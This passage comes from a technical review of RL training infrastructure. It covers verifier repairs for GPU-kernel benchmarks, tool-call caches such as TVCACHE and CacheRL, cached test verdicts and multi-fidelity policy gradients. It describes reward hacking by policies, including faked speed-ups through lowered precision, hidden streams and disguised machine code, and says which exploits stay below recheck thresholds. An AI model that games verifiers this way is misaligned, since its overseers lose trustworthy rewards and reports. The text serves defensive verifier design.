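These checks only work if the input changes between runs, because otherwise a stored answer would also be correct. New values are safest. SOL-ExecBench randomises the inputs in its correctness trials, and in the timing loop it copies the input to a new address before each run. The copying defeats programs that look up a stored answer by the input's address, but probably not those that look it up by the input's values. CUDA-L1 already ran the reference alongside the candidate in every round, so if both used the same input, comparing a few of those outputs would have taken very little extra compute.

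### What the repairs cost

Most of the repairs add little time to a check. Before every timed run, SOL-ExecBench overwrites a 256-megabyte block of memory so that a program can't benefit from data left in the GPU's fast cache. The benchmark's GPU can move 8 terabytes per second, so this takes about 0.03 milliseconds. A verifier could fill a candidate kernel's output memory with invalid values in a similar time, and the kernel would then fail the comparison if it wrote nothing.

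SOL-ExecBench compiles and runs each submission in its own process, with a limit of 300 seconds, and the verifier calculates the reference outputs separately. A program therefore can't alter the verifier for later submissions or find the reference's answer in its own leftover memory. This isolation adds time, since starting a new process on a GPU probably takes a few seconds. That would matter if timing took ten seconds, but it hardly matters when timing takes half an hour.

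The ban on extra streams also rejects legitimate programs that use them to do several things at once. METR had the same problem and removed 17 solutions that it couldn't time reliably. Li and colleagues instead made the timer wait for every stream before stopping, which keeps the legitimate programs but works only if the verifier can identify all the streams. Lin and colleagues accept the ban because large language-model kernels typically gain little from multiple streams. In a training run, the policy would learn to avoid extra streams.

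Reading the code can catch exploits that no runtime check anticipates. SOL-ExecBench has a language model inspect every submission before it runs, and Tehrani and colleagues combine a similar judge with automated analysis of whether the program uses the kernel it defines. But some of NVIDIA's agents submitted compiled machine code disguised as text, so a reviewer had no source code to read. Lin and colleagues also have a person review a submission before adopting it as a new baseline. A training run produces too many programs for a person to review each one, so only some can be selected for closer examination.

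### Rechecking unusually high rewards

CUDA-L1 uses a program's reward to decide whether to measure it again. If the measured speed-up is above 3, or more than twice the previous best, the verifier repeats the measurement on another GPU of the same type. It accepts the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%.

Errors are much more common among extreme results than among ordinary ones. Suppose that one program in 100 is truly more than three times as fast as the reference, and that hardware disturbances give another one in 500 a false speedup reading above 3. One in six of the readings above 3 is then false. Repeating only those measurements adds about 1.2% to the measurement time and removes nearly all the false readings, since two disturbances would rarely produce results within 10% of each other. Repeating every measurement would double the measurement time and remove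 few additional errors of this kind.

High rewards also have the most influence on training. In a hypothetical group of eight programs, seven have genuine speed-ups from 1.0 to 1.6 in steps of 0.1. If the eighth has a genuine speed-up of 1.3, the best program gets an advantage of +1.60. If the eighth instead has a false speed-up of 50, it gets +2.65, and the advantage of the best of the other seven falls to −0.36. The update then makes all seven less likely. In CUDA-L1, a false score can do further harm because high-scoring programs appear as examples in later prompts.

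Li and colleagues tried to limit this by standardising the rewards and clipping them at 1.5. They justify 1.5 by saying that a 1.5-fold speed-up is already significant, but after standardising, 1.5 is a number of standard deviations, not a speed-up. It's also unclear whether the mean and standard deviation come from the group or from a wider set of programs. If it's the group, clipping has almost no effect, because GRPO normalises the clipped rewards again and the false result in this example goes back to about +2.65.

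A reward that levels off at high speeds works better. For a correct program with speed-up $S$, Tehrani and colleagues use

$$r = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(S-0.8)}}$$

This gives 0.55 for matching the baseline, 0.90 for a speed-up of 3 and practically 1 for anything above 10. In the same group of eight, the false result would still get an advantage of +2.50, but the best legitimate program would keep one of +0.16. The policy also gains almost nothing by turning a 10-fold exploit into a 100-fold one, but the same is true of a real improvement of that size.

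Repeating the measurement on another GPU doesn't expose exploits, because a timer that misses some of a program's work on one GPU will miss it on another too. The second measurement needs to work differently, for example by using new input shapes, timing the program another way or checking the timed outputs directly.

CUDA-L1 has one such check. When the reward jumps sharply, a second language model examines the program for signs of gaming, using the three most similar cases from a growing database of known exploits. This can catch exploits that a second GPU can't, but it is weakest against new ones. The Stanford lab similarly advises inspecting high-scoring kernels by hand, because new exploits keep appearing after known ones are fixed.

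A GPU's maximum speed sets a time threshold that doesn't depend on earlier scores. In the Stanford lab's example, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an H100 GPU can do at most about 990 trillion per second at the precision used, so a kernel that does the full multiplication needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. The start-up Wafer used this kind of check to catch a faulty kernel whose running time of 0.02 milliseconds implied a speed far beyond what the chip could reach. The kernel's output was garbage, but it passed the comparison with the correct values, even when the team tested it again, because those values were around 0.00006 and the tolerance was 0.001.

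SOL-ExecBench calculates such a limit for every problem and flags any faster result for investigation. The limit may be wrong, because it assumes that the program has to do all the arithmetic in the reference, and some inputs allow shortcuts. If the reference is slow, a false speed-up can also stay within the limit. Lin and colleagues found that a kernel can be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times as long as the hardware limit. Such a kernel could fake another tenfold speed-up without crossing the limit.

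Exploits that produce smaller speed-ups can stay below all these thresholds. Once the best legitimate program for a task has reached a speed-up of 1.45, CUDA-L1's rule accepts speed-ups of up to 2.9 without a second measurement. Three quarters of the final CUDA-L1 programs had speed-ups of 2.25 or less, so a false 2.9 would beat most legitimate results. Lowering precision, the most common exploit in NVIDIA's count, can easily produce a speed-up in this range. If data movement limits a program's speed, halving the size of each number can at most double that speed.

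If the verifier rejects exploits that appear to give a tenfold speed-up but rewards those that appear to give a twofold one, training will favour the second kind, even if the policy has no information about the threshold. The trainer therefore also needs to run the stricter check on a random sample of programs below the threshold. If 5% of these programs use an exploit that the stricter check can recognise, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one.

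## Reusing earlier results: TVCACHE and looser caches

Training often repeats work. Eight rollouts on the same repository may all install the same packages, and a policy may submit a program that the verifier has already checked. Reusing a stored result saves this work without changing the outcome if the cache key covers everything that affects the result, including earlier commands and sometimes randomness. TVCACHE, a tool-call cache published by Vijaya Kumar and colleagues in February 2026, comes close to this. Two later systems match calls more loosely. In one of them, rollouts whose calls missed the cache received higher average reward.

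### How long rollouts wait for tools

Vijaya Kumar and colleagues measured the share of rollout time spent on tools in three kinds of training. In terminal tasks, such as compiling code and running tests, the share averaged 43% and exceeded 92% in the slowest 1% of rollouts. It averaged 12% for questions about videos and 7% for database queries. A cache can save no more than these shares, so even instant database queries would have shortened the average rollout by only 7%.

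Resetting an environment can take longer than using it. *RollArt* (2025) reports that when environments timed out, the average time rose to 513 seconds, and resets took 78% of rollout time.

A waiting rollout leaves a GPU idle only if the GPU has nothing else to do. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) describes a trainer that runs many rollouts at once, so that some generate text while others wait for tools. In *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026), a fully asynchronous system kept its GPUs 93.2% busy on average, compared with 45.2% for veRL, a widely used training framework. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues ran their terminal tasks in veRL, so better scheduling might have hidden some of the waiting that their cache removed. But scheduling doesn't reduce the fees for outside services, or help much when a whole batch waits for one slow rollout.

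### A tree of earlier calls

TVCACHE keeps a tree of tool calls for each task. Each node holds a call, its result and sometimes a snapshot of the sandbox, the isolated environment where the tools run. A path from the root is a sequence of calls that some rollout has made.

Suppose the first rollout reads a file, applies a patch and reads the file again. The tree now has one branch with three nodes, and the nodes for the two reads hold different text. A second rollout that makes the same three calls gets all three results from the tree, including the patched text for the second read. A third rollout reads the file, which is a cache hit, and then applies a different patch. That patch isn't in the tree, so TVCACHE runs it in a real sandbox and starts a new branch. When this rollout reads the file again, the result goes on the new branch, so the tree now holds three results for the same read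 command, each in its own node.

In longest-prefix matching, TVCACHE searches for the longest sequence of stored calls that matches the start of the current rollout. A call is a hit only if the match covers the rollout's whole history and the call itself. On a miss, TVCACHE copies (forks) the snapshot at the end of the matching part and runs the remaining calls in the copy. The stored snapshot stays unchanged, so several rollouts can start from it at once.

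Saving a snapshot after every call would take too much time and memory. TVCACHE saves one only when the call took longer to run than the sandbox would take to save and restore, as with a long compilation but not a short file read. According to the paper, if the matching part ends at a call without a snapshot, TVCACHE reruns the whole history in a new sandbox. Starting from the nearest earlier snapshot would avoid repeating a long compilation just because a short file read followed it.

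Matching the whole history favours short rollouts. If each call matches an existing branch with probability $q$, provided all the calls before it did, the expected share of hits among $n$ calls is

$$\frac{q+q^2+\cdots+q^n}{n}$$

With $q=0.8$, this is 65% for three calls, 36% for ten and 13% for 30. The study capped terminal rollouts at 2,048 tokens. In *Libra* (2026), average output grew from about 2,500 to 11,500 tokens during training, so agents that work for longer may get much lower hit rates, though the early calls they share may still be the slow ones, such as installing packages.

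### How much of the speed-up came from caching

Average hit rates were 33% for database queries and 64% for videos, and the video runs reached 74% in their best epoch. The terminal tasks had much lower hit rates but the largest reductions in tool time.

| Model and terminal tasks | Average hit rate | Median call without TVCACHE | Median call with TVCACHE | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, easy | 20.2% | 8.67 s | 1.40 s | 6.2 |
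| 4 billion parameters, medium | 14.2% | 18.68 s | 2.70 s | 6.9 |
| 14 billion parameters, easy | 25.3% | 8.07 s | 2.35 s | 3.4 |
| 14 billion parameters, medium | 16.7% | 36.23 s | 6.53 s | 5.5 |

The largest speed-up, the one highlighted in the abstract, came with the lowest hit rate, 14.2%. Cache hits alone are unlikely to explain it. If those hits took no time and the other calls took as long as before, the median call time would only fall to what had been the 42nd percentile. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues explain in an appendix that most of the gain came from preparing sandboxes in advance, which removed the time needed to start and stop containers for every rollout. A trainer can keep clean containers ready without storing any results, so it is probably best to do that first and then measure what a cache would add.

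The other two workloads also saved less time than their reported figures suggest. For database queries, a cache hit took 6.5 milliseconds and a miss took 56.6. The paper multiplies the 8.7-fold speed-up of a hit by the 33% hit rate to get an expected 2.9-fold speed-up. But two thirds of the queries missed the cache and took the full time, so the average was about 40 milliseconds and the speed-up about 1.4-fold. The network accounted for 55.8 of the 56.6 milliseconds. Since the queries only read data, a copy of the database next to the trainer would have made nearly all of them fast.

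In the video tasks, every rollout had to load and preprocess the video first, and these two calls had the highest hit rates. But they took almost no time, because the team had processed the videos beforehand. The slowest tool, which answered free-text questions about objects in the video, had one of the lowest hit rates because rollouts worded the same question differently. The cache still reduced the tokens used for captions from a paid service by a factor of three.

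### When the same history gives a different result

The researchers also found that training reward curves were similar with and without TVCACHE on all three workloads, as they should be if the cache is exact. This makes a large effect on rewards unlikely, but an average over thousands of calls wouldn't reveal a few wrong results.

The stated assumptions behind the exactness guarantee are that a tool's output depends only on its arguments and the state of the sandbox, and that any tool a designer marks as stateless leaves that state unchanged. The proof also relies on the unstated assumption that a call's effect on the sandbox is repeatable. A command that reads the clock, draws a random number or downloads the latest version of a package can break these assumptions.

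Without a cache, a network fault that makes 5% of package installations fail would affect about one rollout in 20 on each task. TVCACHE reuses the first rollout's result for every later rollout that starts the same way, even in later epochs. If all 95 medium tasks began with an installation, about five would always fail at that step and the others never would. The average failure rate would be the same, but the policy would get misleading experience on those five tasks.

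The policy might even learn to issue the installation command twice, a habit that only makes sense with the cache. When the policy retries the installation, the history is one call longer, so the retry is a miss and runs for real. If it succeeds, the tree stores a failure followed by a success, and in every later rollout on that task the command fails once and then works. The outcome is worse for a tool marked as stateless, because the retry has the same key and returns the same failure. Leaving timeouts and network errors out of the cache avoids both problems.

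By default, TVCACHE treats every tool as changing the sandbox, which is safe but produces fewer cache hits. Only the video workload skipped stateless calls when matching histories, and it had just two tools that changed the sandbox. Terminal commands are harder to classify. For example, a test run may leave compiled files that affect the next command, even though it seems only to read the code.

A restored sandbox may also differ from the original. For the terminal tasks, the team used Docker's commit function to save each container's files, environment variables and working directory, but this function doesn't save running programs. If one call starts a web server in the background, the server will be missing after a restore. A rollout that began the same way would then get an error when a later call tried to use the server, even though the first rollout didn't. Rerunning the whole history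 would start the server again, so a designer could disable snapshots for tasks that need background programs.

### Matching on less

*MM-VeriAgent* (Li, Xia and colleagues, September 2026) trained a policy to detect misinformation in posts that combine an image and text. The policy could call nine tools, such as a web search and a detector of AI-generated images. Before training, another language model worked through every training post five times and stored the output of each tool it called. During training, the cache looked up outputs by only the post and the tool's name. Every call was a hit, and caching reduced the time per sample from 40.3 seconds to 6.5.

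Although the key is short, the match is nearly exact because each tool takes its arguments from the post and no tool changes the state for the next. The policy chooses only which tool to call. Each post has only nine possible calls, so running each tool once would also have guaranteed a hit. The main weakness is that web search results change over time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that tools with free-form arguments or changing outputs would need finer matching and versioned results.

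Supervised training on 8,000 posts brought the policy to 59.6% accuracy at identifying the type of misinformation. Reinforcement learning on another 2,000 posts, using these stored outputs, raised accuracy to 70.4%. Using the 2,000 posts for more supervised training instead gave only 59.8%.

In *CacheRL* (June 2026), Islam, Thakur and colleagues took a greater risk by training a 4-billion-parameter policy on tasks involving 1,185 tools without running any of them. Results came from a cache of 40,850 stored calls. If a new call had the same tool and arguments as a stored one, the cache returned the stored result. Otherwise it returned the result of the most similar call or, if none was similar enough, any result from the same tool.

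| System | What has to match | What happens otherwise | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVCACHE | The current call and all earlier calls that may change the state | The tool runs | 14% to 64% on average |
| MM-VeriAgent | The post and the tool's name | The tool runs | 100% |
| CacheRL | The tool and its arguments | The cache returns a similar call's result, or any result from the tool | 50% exact, 17% similar, 33% same tool only |

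In one of Islam and colleagues' examples, the policy queries the weather in San Francisco and the cache returns the weather in San Jose. The policy reads the result correctly but gives a wrong answer. The full check would run the real tool, so this cache changes the task as well as the reward.

The paper applies the percentages in the last row to both individual calls and whole rollouts, but they are unlikely to be correct for both. The policy made about 4.5 calls per rollout, so if each call independently had a 50% chance of an exact match, only about 4% of rollouts would consist entirely of exact matches.

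### A higher reward for missing the cache

Islam and colleagues didn't want to penalise the policy for the cache's mistakes. They therefore made the reward depend less on the final answer when the stored results were unreliable:

$$R = \alpha\,R_{\text{answer}} + (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{process}}$$

A language model grades the answer, and fixed rules grade the process on features such as valid tool names and a non-empty answer. The worst match in the rollout determines $\alpha$, which is 0.6 if every call matches exactly, 0.3 if the worst match is a similar call, and 0.1 if the worst match shares only the tool.

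The process score is much easier to earn than the answer score, averaging 0.94 against 0.34, so a lower $\alpha$ usually means a higher reward. The average reward was 0.63 for rollouts with only exact matches, 0.73 when the worst match was a similar call and 0.81 when it was only the same tool. With a process score of 0.94, a rollout with only exact matches and an answer rated four out of five earns 0.86, while one with a worthless answer earns 0.85 if one call matched only by tool.

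GRPO turns this difference into a training signal. If half of a group had exact matches and earned 0.63 each, and the other half matched only by tool and earned 0.81 each, the advantages would be −1 for the first half and +1 for the second. The update would therefore make unusual arguments more likely, whether or not they were sensible.

A badly formed call can earn the same bonus. If the policy leaves out the date in a flight search, for example, a real tool would return an error, but this cache can return flights from another search. The process score checks that the tool's name is valid and ignores the arguments, so the policy has little reason to get them right. *Libra* found that failed calls normally lead a model to diagnose the problem and try again, but the policy can't practise this if the cache always returns a plausible result.

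There is no direct evidence that Islam and colleagues' policy exploited this. Their training kept the policy close to the starting model, and its reward rose only from 0.756 to 0.779. But they report that on unfamiliar tools the policy guessed the arguments instead of reading the tool's description carefully, and scored 15% to 20% lower. Training that tolerates wrong arguments could encourage this guessing, although the policy might have learned it during earlier supervised training.

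The reported benefit of the weighting is also uncertain. Switching to it raised the best validation reward from 0.614 to 0.742, but the reward before any reinforcement learning also rose, from 0.607 to 0.711. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from changing how the rollouts were scored, and perhaps from fixing a fault that had kept exact matches at 1%. Islam and colleagues conclude that the quality of the cached results limits what reinforcement learning can add, and recommend running the real tools next.

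TVCACHE doesn't reward malformed calls in this way. A call with a new mistake is a cache miss, so the real tool runs and returns its error. Any rollout containing a badly formatted call also gets a reward of −1, lower than the 0 for a wrong answer.

A looser cache could add similar protection by checking the arguments against the tool's description before the lookup and returning an error if they don't fit. This check takes almost no time, but San Jose and San Francisco would both pass it. For valid arguments that aren't in the cache, the trainer can run the real tool or set the rollout's advantage to zero. If it has to use the approximate result, it could compare the rollout only with others whose matches were equally good, so that a poor match no longer earns a bonus.

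### What a stored verdict depends on

A trainer can also store the verifier's verdict on a finished program. This saves time only if the policy writes the same program again, which it rarely does for long programs. Stored verdicts are more promising for short outputs, such as final answers in mathematics that a judge compares with a key. Many rollouts give the same wrong or oddly written answer, so the trainer can reuse one verdict for all of them.

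The verdict depends on much more than the program, and the key has to contain all of it.

| Part of the key | What can happen if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Program, with every file it uses | A submission that changes only a helper file gets the old verdict |
| Tests and expected outputs | A program keeps its pass after the designers add a test that it fails |
| Environment, including compiler, libraries and hardware | A pass with one library version counts for another |
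| Time and memory limits | A pass with a generous limit counts under a strict one |
| Random seed | One lucky set of test inputs decides every later reward |
| Verifier version, including any judge model | An exploit keeps earning its reward after the designers fix the flaw |

Software developers have long dealt with the same problem, because they don't want to rerun every test after each small change. VirtusLab's *1.2.1 Test Caching*, a guide to the build tool Bazel, explains that Bazel computes its cache key from the test program, the files it needs, the command-line options and the environment. Bazel's *Test encyclopedia* adds that a test should use only resources that it declares. If a test depends on a running database or the system clock, Bazel can reuse an old pass after the database or clock has changed, so it lets developers mark such tests to run every time.

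Cache keys often omit tools that were never declared as inputs. Bazel's documentation warns that it doesn't track a compiler installed outside the project, so two users with different compilers can wrongly share results. A trainer can make the same mistake if it identifies a container by a name such as "latest" and someone updates the software behind that name. Using a hash of the container's contents instead would avoid this, because the hash would change with the update.

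Developers disagree about whether a cached test pass should be reused when the time limit changes. The Go programming language's built-in test cache reuses a pass regardless of the limit, on the grounds that a cached test takes no time. A contributor, bcmills (2019), objected in *cmd/go* that passing with a ten-minute limit shouldn't imply passing with a ten-second one. Bazel's remote cache key includes the time limit, according to VirtusLab's *6.2.1 How Remote Cache Keys Work*. A reinforcement learning trainer could store how long each test took and reuse a pass under any limit comfortably above that time.

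The same list includes a salt, an arbitrary value that makes otherwise identical keys different. Changing it effectively empties the cache. A trainer could use the verifier's version as the salt, so that fixing a flaw stops the cache from returning the flawed version's verdicts. Without such a salt, in the CUDA-L1 run, for example, programs that did their work on another stream would have kept earning rewards from speed-ups cached before the team repaired its timer.

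The seed matters whenever the verifier chooses tests at random. As in the DeepCoder example, a program that fails one test in 100 passes a random draw of 15 tests 85% of the time. If the cache stores that pass for the program regardless of seed, the verifier never makes the later draws that could have caught the error.

Storing a result for each test solves this and can also improve the check. Each new draw requires running only the tests that the program hasn't had before, and any recorded failure permanently rejects the program. After ten draws, the probability that the failing test has been drawn is $1-0.85^{10}$, or 80%. Separate results also help when the tests change, because a new test needs only one run per stored program. VirtusLab describes a bank that divided its tests in a similar way, so that after each change it reran only the tests that the change could affect. A test suite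 that would take 38 hours on one processor core typically finished in about nine minutes, partly because many machines shared the work.

### Flaky tests and permanent passes

Even a complete cache key doesn't guarantee a repeatable verdict. jmmv.dev's *bazel remote execution* (2025) notes that sharing results is safe only if running the same action again gives the same output, which isn't always true. A program with a timing bug can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next, even on the same machine.

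By default, Bazel stores passes and reruns failures, so that an accidental failure doesn't block a developer until something changes. For training, the same rule gives a flaky program an unlimited number of attempts and keeps its first success. If the program passes with probability $p$ each time, the chance that it holds a permanent pass after $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For a wrong program that passes 30% of the time, this is $1-0.7^{10}$, or 0.97, after ten tries. The effect can matter within a single training step. If all eight samples in a group are copies of the program and the verifier checks them one after another, 73% of them earn the reward on average instead of 30%.

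The table compares four storage rules. The correct program in the last column passes only 82% of the time, as in the earlier example of 200 slightly flaky tests.

| What the cache stores | Chance that a wrong program that passes 30% of the time is rewarded on its tenth check | Chance for a correct program that passes 82% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 82% |
| The first verdict, pass or fail | 30% | 82% |
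| Passes only | 97% | Nearly 100% |
| Failures only | Under 0.001% | 14% |

Storing the first verdict keeps the average reward right, but a program that passes or fails by chance keeps that verdict permanently. Storing only passes or only failures biases the average towards the stored verdict. Requiring two passes in a row before storing a pass slows this bias but doesn't stop it. The wrong program passes both runs in 9% of these paired attempts, so after ten pairs there is a 61% chance that it has a permanently stored pass.

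Which verdicts to store depends on which are more reliable. A proof checker can safely store passes and retry failures, since a proof that passes once is valid even if the solver sometimes runs out of time. For ordinary tests, the trainer can store a "wrong answer" verdict if the program has no randomness, but it should not reuse a timeout in other rollouts.

Programs that use random numbers or several threads are best left out of the cache, because their results can vary between runs and a lucky pass would be stored permanently. A policy could then get more reward by resubmitting a guess until it passes than by solving the problem. It could learn this without discovering the cache, because a program with a stored pass is rewarded every time it appears, so the updates make it more common.

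A cache also hides flaky tests, because it returns a stored verdict instead of running the test again. When Go's developers discussed caching test results in 2017, one objection was that people would be much less likely to notice their flaky tests. VirtusLab's *1.2.7 Test Output & Debugging* explains that Bazel turns the cache off when a developer asks for several runs of the same test. A trainer can do something similar by rerunning a small random share of its cache hits.

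If the trainer reran 2% of hits, a stored pass for the program in the example would earn about 70 rewards on average before a rerun contradicted it. Rerunning the first hit on every stored pass would catch the program 70% of the time before it earned a second reward, and would take little computation because most stored programs never appear again.

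## Mixing cheap and accurate simulators: multi-fidelity policy gradients

Replacing an accurate simulator with a fast, crude one changes the rewards, and the policy can learn to exploit the difference. *Multi-fidelity policy gradients* (MFPG) use the crude simulator only to cancel some of the random noise in a small number of accurate results. Under ideal conditions, the average update is the same as with the accurate simulator alone. In October 2026, a version of the method trained a simulated humanoid robot about as well as a standard method that used 16 times as much accurate data, although this required allowing some bias.

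The same arithmetic applies to test suites. A verifier can run the full suite on only one in ten of the programs that pass a quick check and still give every program the right reward on average. This no longer holds after the usual GRPO normalisation.

### Pooling, correcting and cancelling noise

Engineers often have several models of the same system. For example, a robot simulator that includes air resistance has higher fidelity than one based only on the simple laws of motion (Khairy and Balaprakash, 2022, *Multifidelity Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*). In 2016, Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger worked out how to divide a fixed budget between such models when estimating an average.

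Early multi-fidelity reinforcement learning moved the learner between simulators. In Cutler, Walsh and How's 2015 scheme, the learner uses what it found in a crude simulator to guide exploration in a more accurate one, and can return to the crude one later. As Khairy and Balaprakash point out, the scheme assumes that the best achievable value of each action differs between simulators by no more than a known amount. A designer can rarely be sure of this bound in advance.

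Other methods combine data from both simulators in every update. *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to do this. Pooling trains on all the data together. Correcting adjusts the cheap data first, for example by lowering the reward for movements that the accurate simulator would be unlikely to produce. In both, part of the reward still comes from the cheap simulator, so the policy can exploit any remaining errors. The third way is a *control variate*, a second quantity that has a known average and is correlated with the one being estimated. It adds no reward of its own and only cancels noise that the two quantities share.

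### How a wrong simulator can give the right average

Suppose a rollout scores 120 in the accurate simulator. The trainer repeats it in the low-fidelity simulator with the same starting position and random choices, and it scores 100 there, where the policy averages 80. The rollout was probably lucky by about 20 points, so subtracting 20 from 120 gives a better estimate of the policy's quality. This correction uses only the difference between the low-fidelity score and the low-fidelity average, so it can work even if that simulator's scores are all far too low or too high.

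Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, write the corrected result as

$$Z = X_{\text{acc}} + c\,(X_{\text{cheap}} - \mu_{\text{cheap}})$$

where $X_{\text{acc}}$ and $X_{\text{cheap}}$ are the results of the paired rollouts, $\mu_{\text{cheap}}$ is the average cheap result and $c$ is a fixed number, −1 in the example. The bracket averages zero, so $Z$ has the same average as $X_{\text{acc}}$ whatever the value of $c$.

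This also removes the reward for exploiting the low-fidelity simulator. If the policy exploits a bug that adds 50 points to every low-fidelity rollout, the paired result and the average both rise by 50, and $Z$ stays the same. A bug that affects only some rollouts adds noise, but no reward on average. With pooled data, the extra points would count toward the policy's reward.

The value of $c$ affects only the noise. The variance of $Z$ is

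$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \mathrm{Var}(X_{\text{acc}}) + 2c\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_{\text{acc}}, X_{\text{cheap}}) + c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_{\text{cheap}})$$

This is a quadratic in $c$, and its lowest point is at $c^* = -\mathrm{Cov}(X_{\text{acc}}, X_{\text{cheap}})/\mathrm{Var}(X_{\text{cheap}})$. Substituting that value gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = (1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(X_{\text{acc}})$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the paired results. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, as if the trainer had about five times as many accurate rollouts. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 75%. Negative correlations help just as much, because only the square matters.

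In training, $X$ combines the log-probability of each action with the rewards that followed, so it is not the score itself. The gradient of $X$ is the rollout's contribution to the update. Liu and colleagues choose $c$ to reduce the variance of $X$ before taking the gradient, so the noise in the update may not fall by exactly the same factor.

The trainer also has to estimate $c$. If it uses the same rollouts for the estimate and the update, $c$ is no longer fixed, and a small bias can return.

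The cheap average needs estimating too, which takes many cheap rollouts. In their 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues apply the result from Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger to this problem. With $m_{\text{acc}}$ accurate rollouts and $m_{\text{cheap}}$ cheap ones, the variance of the final average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X_{\text{acc}})\left[\frac{1-\rho^2}{m_{\text{acc}}} + \frac{\rho^2}{m_{\text{cheap}}}\right]$$

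If an accurate rollout takes $k$ times as much compute as a low-fidelity one, the best number of low-fidelity rollouts per accurate one is $\sqrt{k\rho^2/(1-\rho^2)}$, or 1 if that is larger. For a correlation $\rho$ of 0.9 and $k = 100$, that is about 21. The table gives the variance at the best mix as a fraction of the variance from using the same compute for accurate rollouts alone.

| Correlation | Cheap rollouts are free | They cost 1/100 as much | They cost 1/10 as much |
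|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% | 28% | 52% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 61% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 84% | 105% |

In the worst case shown, mixing the simulators is slightly worse than ignoring the cheap one.

### Pairing the rollouts

A high correlation depends on making the two rollouts as alike as possible. A robot policy typically outputs an average action and a spread, and the trainer adds random noise scaled by that spread. Liu and colleagues draw the noise in advance, run the rollout in the accurate simulator, then reset the low-fidelity simulator to the same starting state and reuse the noise there. The two rollouts can still diverge because the physics differs and the policy reacts to each robot's state.

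The experiments used three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". The standard simulator served as the low-fidelity one. The high-fidelity one multiplied gravity or friction by between 0.5 and 5. Each update used 100 steps of high-fidelity data and up to 100 times as much low-fidelity data.

On the hopper and the walker, MFPG significantly beat training on high-fidelity data alone in all eight settings with factors from 0.5 to 2. None of the alternatives (training on low-fidelity data alone, or correcting its rewards with DARC or PAR) did so in all eight, though some had larger gains in individual settings.

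The low-fidelity data was misleading for the half-cheetah. Training on it alone, or with DARC, was significantly worse than training only on high-fidelity data. MFPG neither helped nor hurt much, and PAR did best, but only after separate tuning for each task. When gravity on the hopper changed fivefold, the correlation fell to nearly zero and MFPG gave no improvement.

MFPG's main advantage in these experiments was therefore reliability. Liu and colleagues counted how often each method's median final score fell below half the score from accurate data alone. This happened in two of 39 settings with MFPG, four with PAR, 12 with DARC and 13 with low-fidelity data alone. MFPG also helped most when accurate data was scarce. Its benefit was large with 100 or 200 accurate steps per update and mostly disappeared above 500.

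In a more extreme test, the low-fidelity simulator returned the negative of the true reward. A hopper trained only on that simulator learned to end each episode as quickly as possible. MFPG did much better than training on either simulator alone. The paired results were negatively correlated, so $c$ changed sign, and the reversed rewards still helped identify which rollouts had been lucky.

### Extending the method to PPO

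The first version of MFPG used REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy-gradient methods. Robot training more often uses PPO, which updates the policy several times on the same data and collects short segments of rollouts from many simulators at once. An early preprint simply replaced REINFORCE with PPO, and this version sometimes performed worse than PPO trained on accurate data alone.

Liu and colleagues trace this to two problems. First, paired rollouts drift apart over a long episode, which weakens the correlation. For example, one robot may fall while the other is still walking. Second, the trainer has to estimate $c$ from very little data from the accurate simulator, and a bad estimate adds noise. If the correlation is 0.2 and the two results have equal variance, the best $c$ is −0.2, which removes 4% of the variance, while a $c$ of −1 would increase it by 60%.

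A newer version of the method, MFPG-PPO, restarts the paired low-fidelity rollouts at short intervals from states recorded in the accurate simulator. It re-estimates $c$ as the policy changes, and applies the correction only if the correlation is distinguishable from zero with 90% confidence and the corrected results vary less than the uncorrected ones. Otherwise, it sets $c$ to zero, which leaves ordinary PPO on data from the accurate simulator. Without these checks, the correction increased the variance in most training iterations, sometimes more than 1,000-fold.

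The hardest simulated task was teaching a humanoid to walk over rough ground. The usual set-up runs 4,096 simulators in parallel. With only 16 accurate simulators, plain PPO got almost no reward, while MFPG-PPO averaged around 40 points. With 8, 16 and 32 accurate simulators, MFPG-PPO matched or beat plain PPO that used 16 times as many.

That comparison counts only data from the accurate simulators. MFPG-PPO ran 16 of those alongside more than 4,096 low-fidelity ones. If each low-fidelity simulator took a tenth of the computing time of an accurate one, together they would take as much as about 410 accurate simulators. Plain PPO needed only 256 accurate simulators to do equally well. In this form, the method makes sense when low-fidelity rollouts take almost no computing time or when something other than computing time limits the number of accurate rollouts.

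Another version adjusts its mix of low- and high-fidelity data to their costs and the current correlation. With an assumed cost ratio of 10, it beat plain PPO in all 16 combinations of task and data budget, though the two didn't use exactly the same amount of high-fidelity data. The fixed-mix version beat PPO in 14 combinations and was indistinguishable from it in the other two. On a four-legged robot, where training on low-fidelity data alone worked well, some methods that learned directly from the low-fidelity rewards gained more than MFPG-PPO.

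Liu and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to pick up a cube, using only four real episodes per update for 80 updates. The policy had been trained in a simulator and initially succeeded in 40.0% of real attempts. MFPG-PPO raised this to 91.7%, while PPO on the real episodes alone reached 55.0%. Across three runs of each method, success rates ranged from 90% to 95% for MFPG-PPO and from 30% to 70% for PPO, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

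The arm needed a different way of estimating $c$. The policy tended to grasp the cube earlier in simulation than in reality, so comparing the two step by step gave a correlation of only about 0.17. Comparing totals for whole episodes gave about 0.6, which in theory leaves 64% of the variance instead of 97%. But each update had only four episodes, and therefore four pairs, so the trainer had to average its estimates over recent updates.

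### The bias that MFPG-PPO accepts

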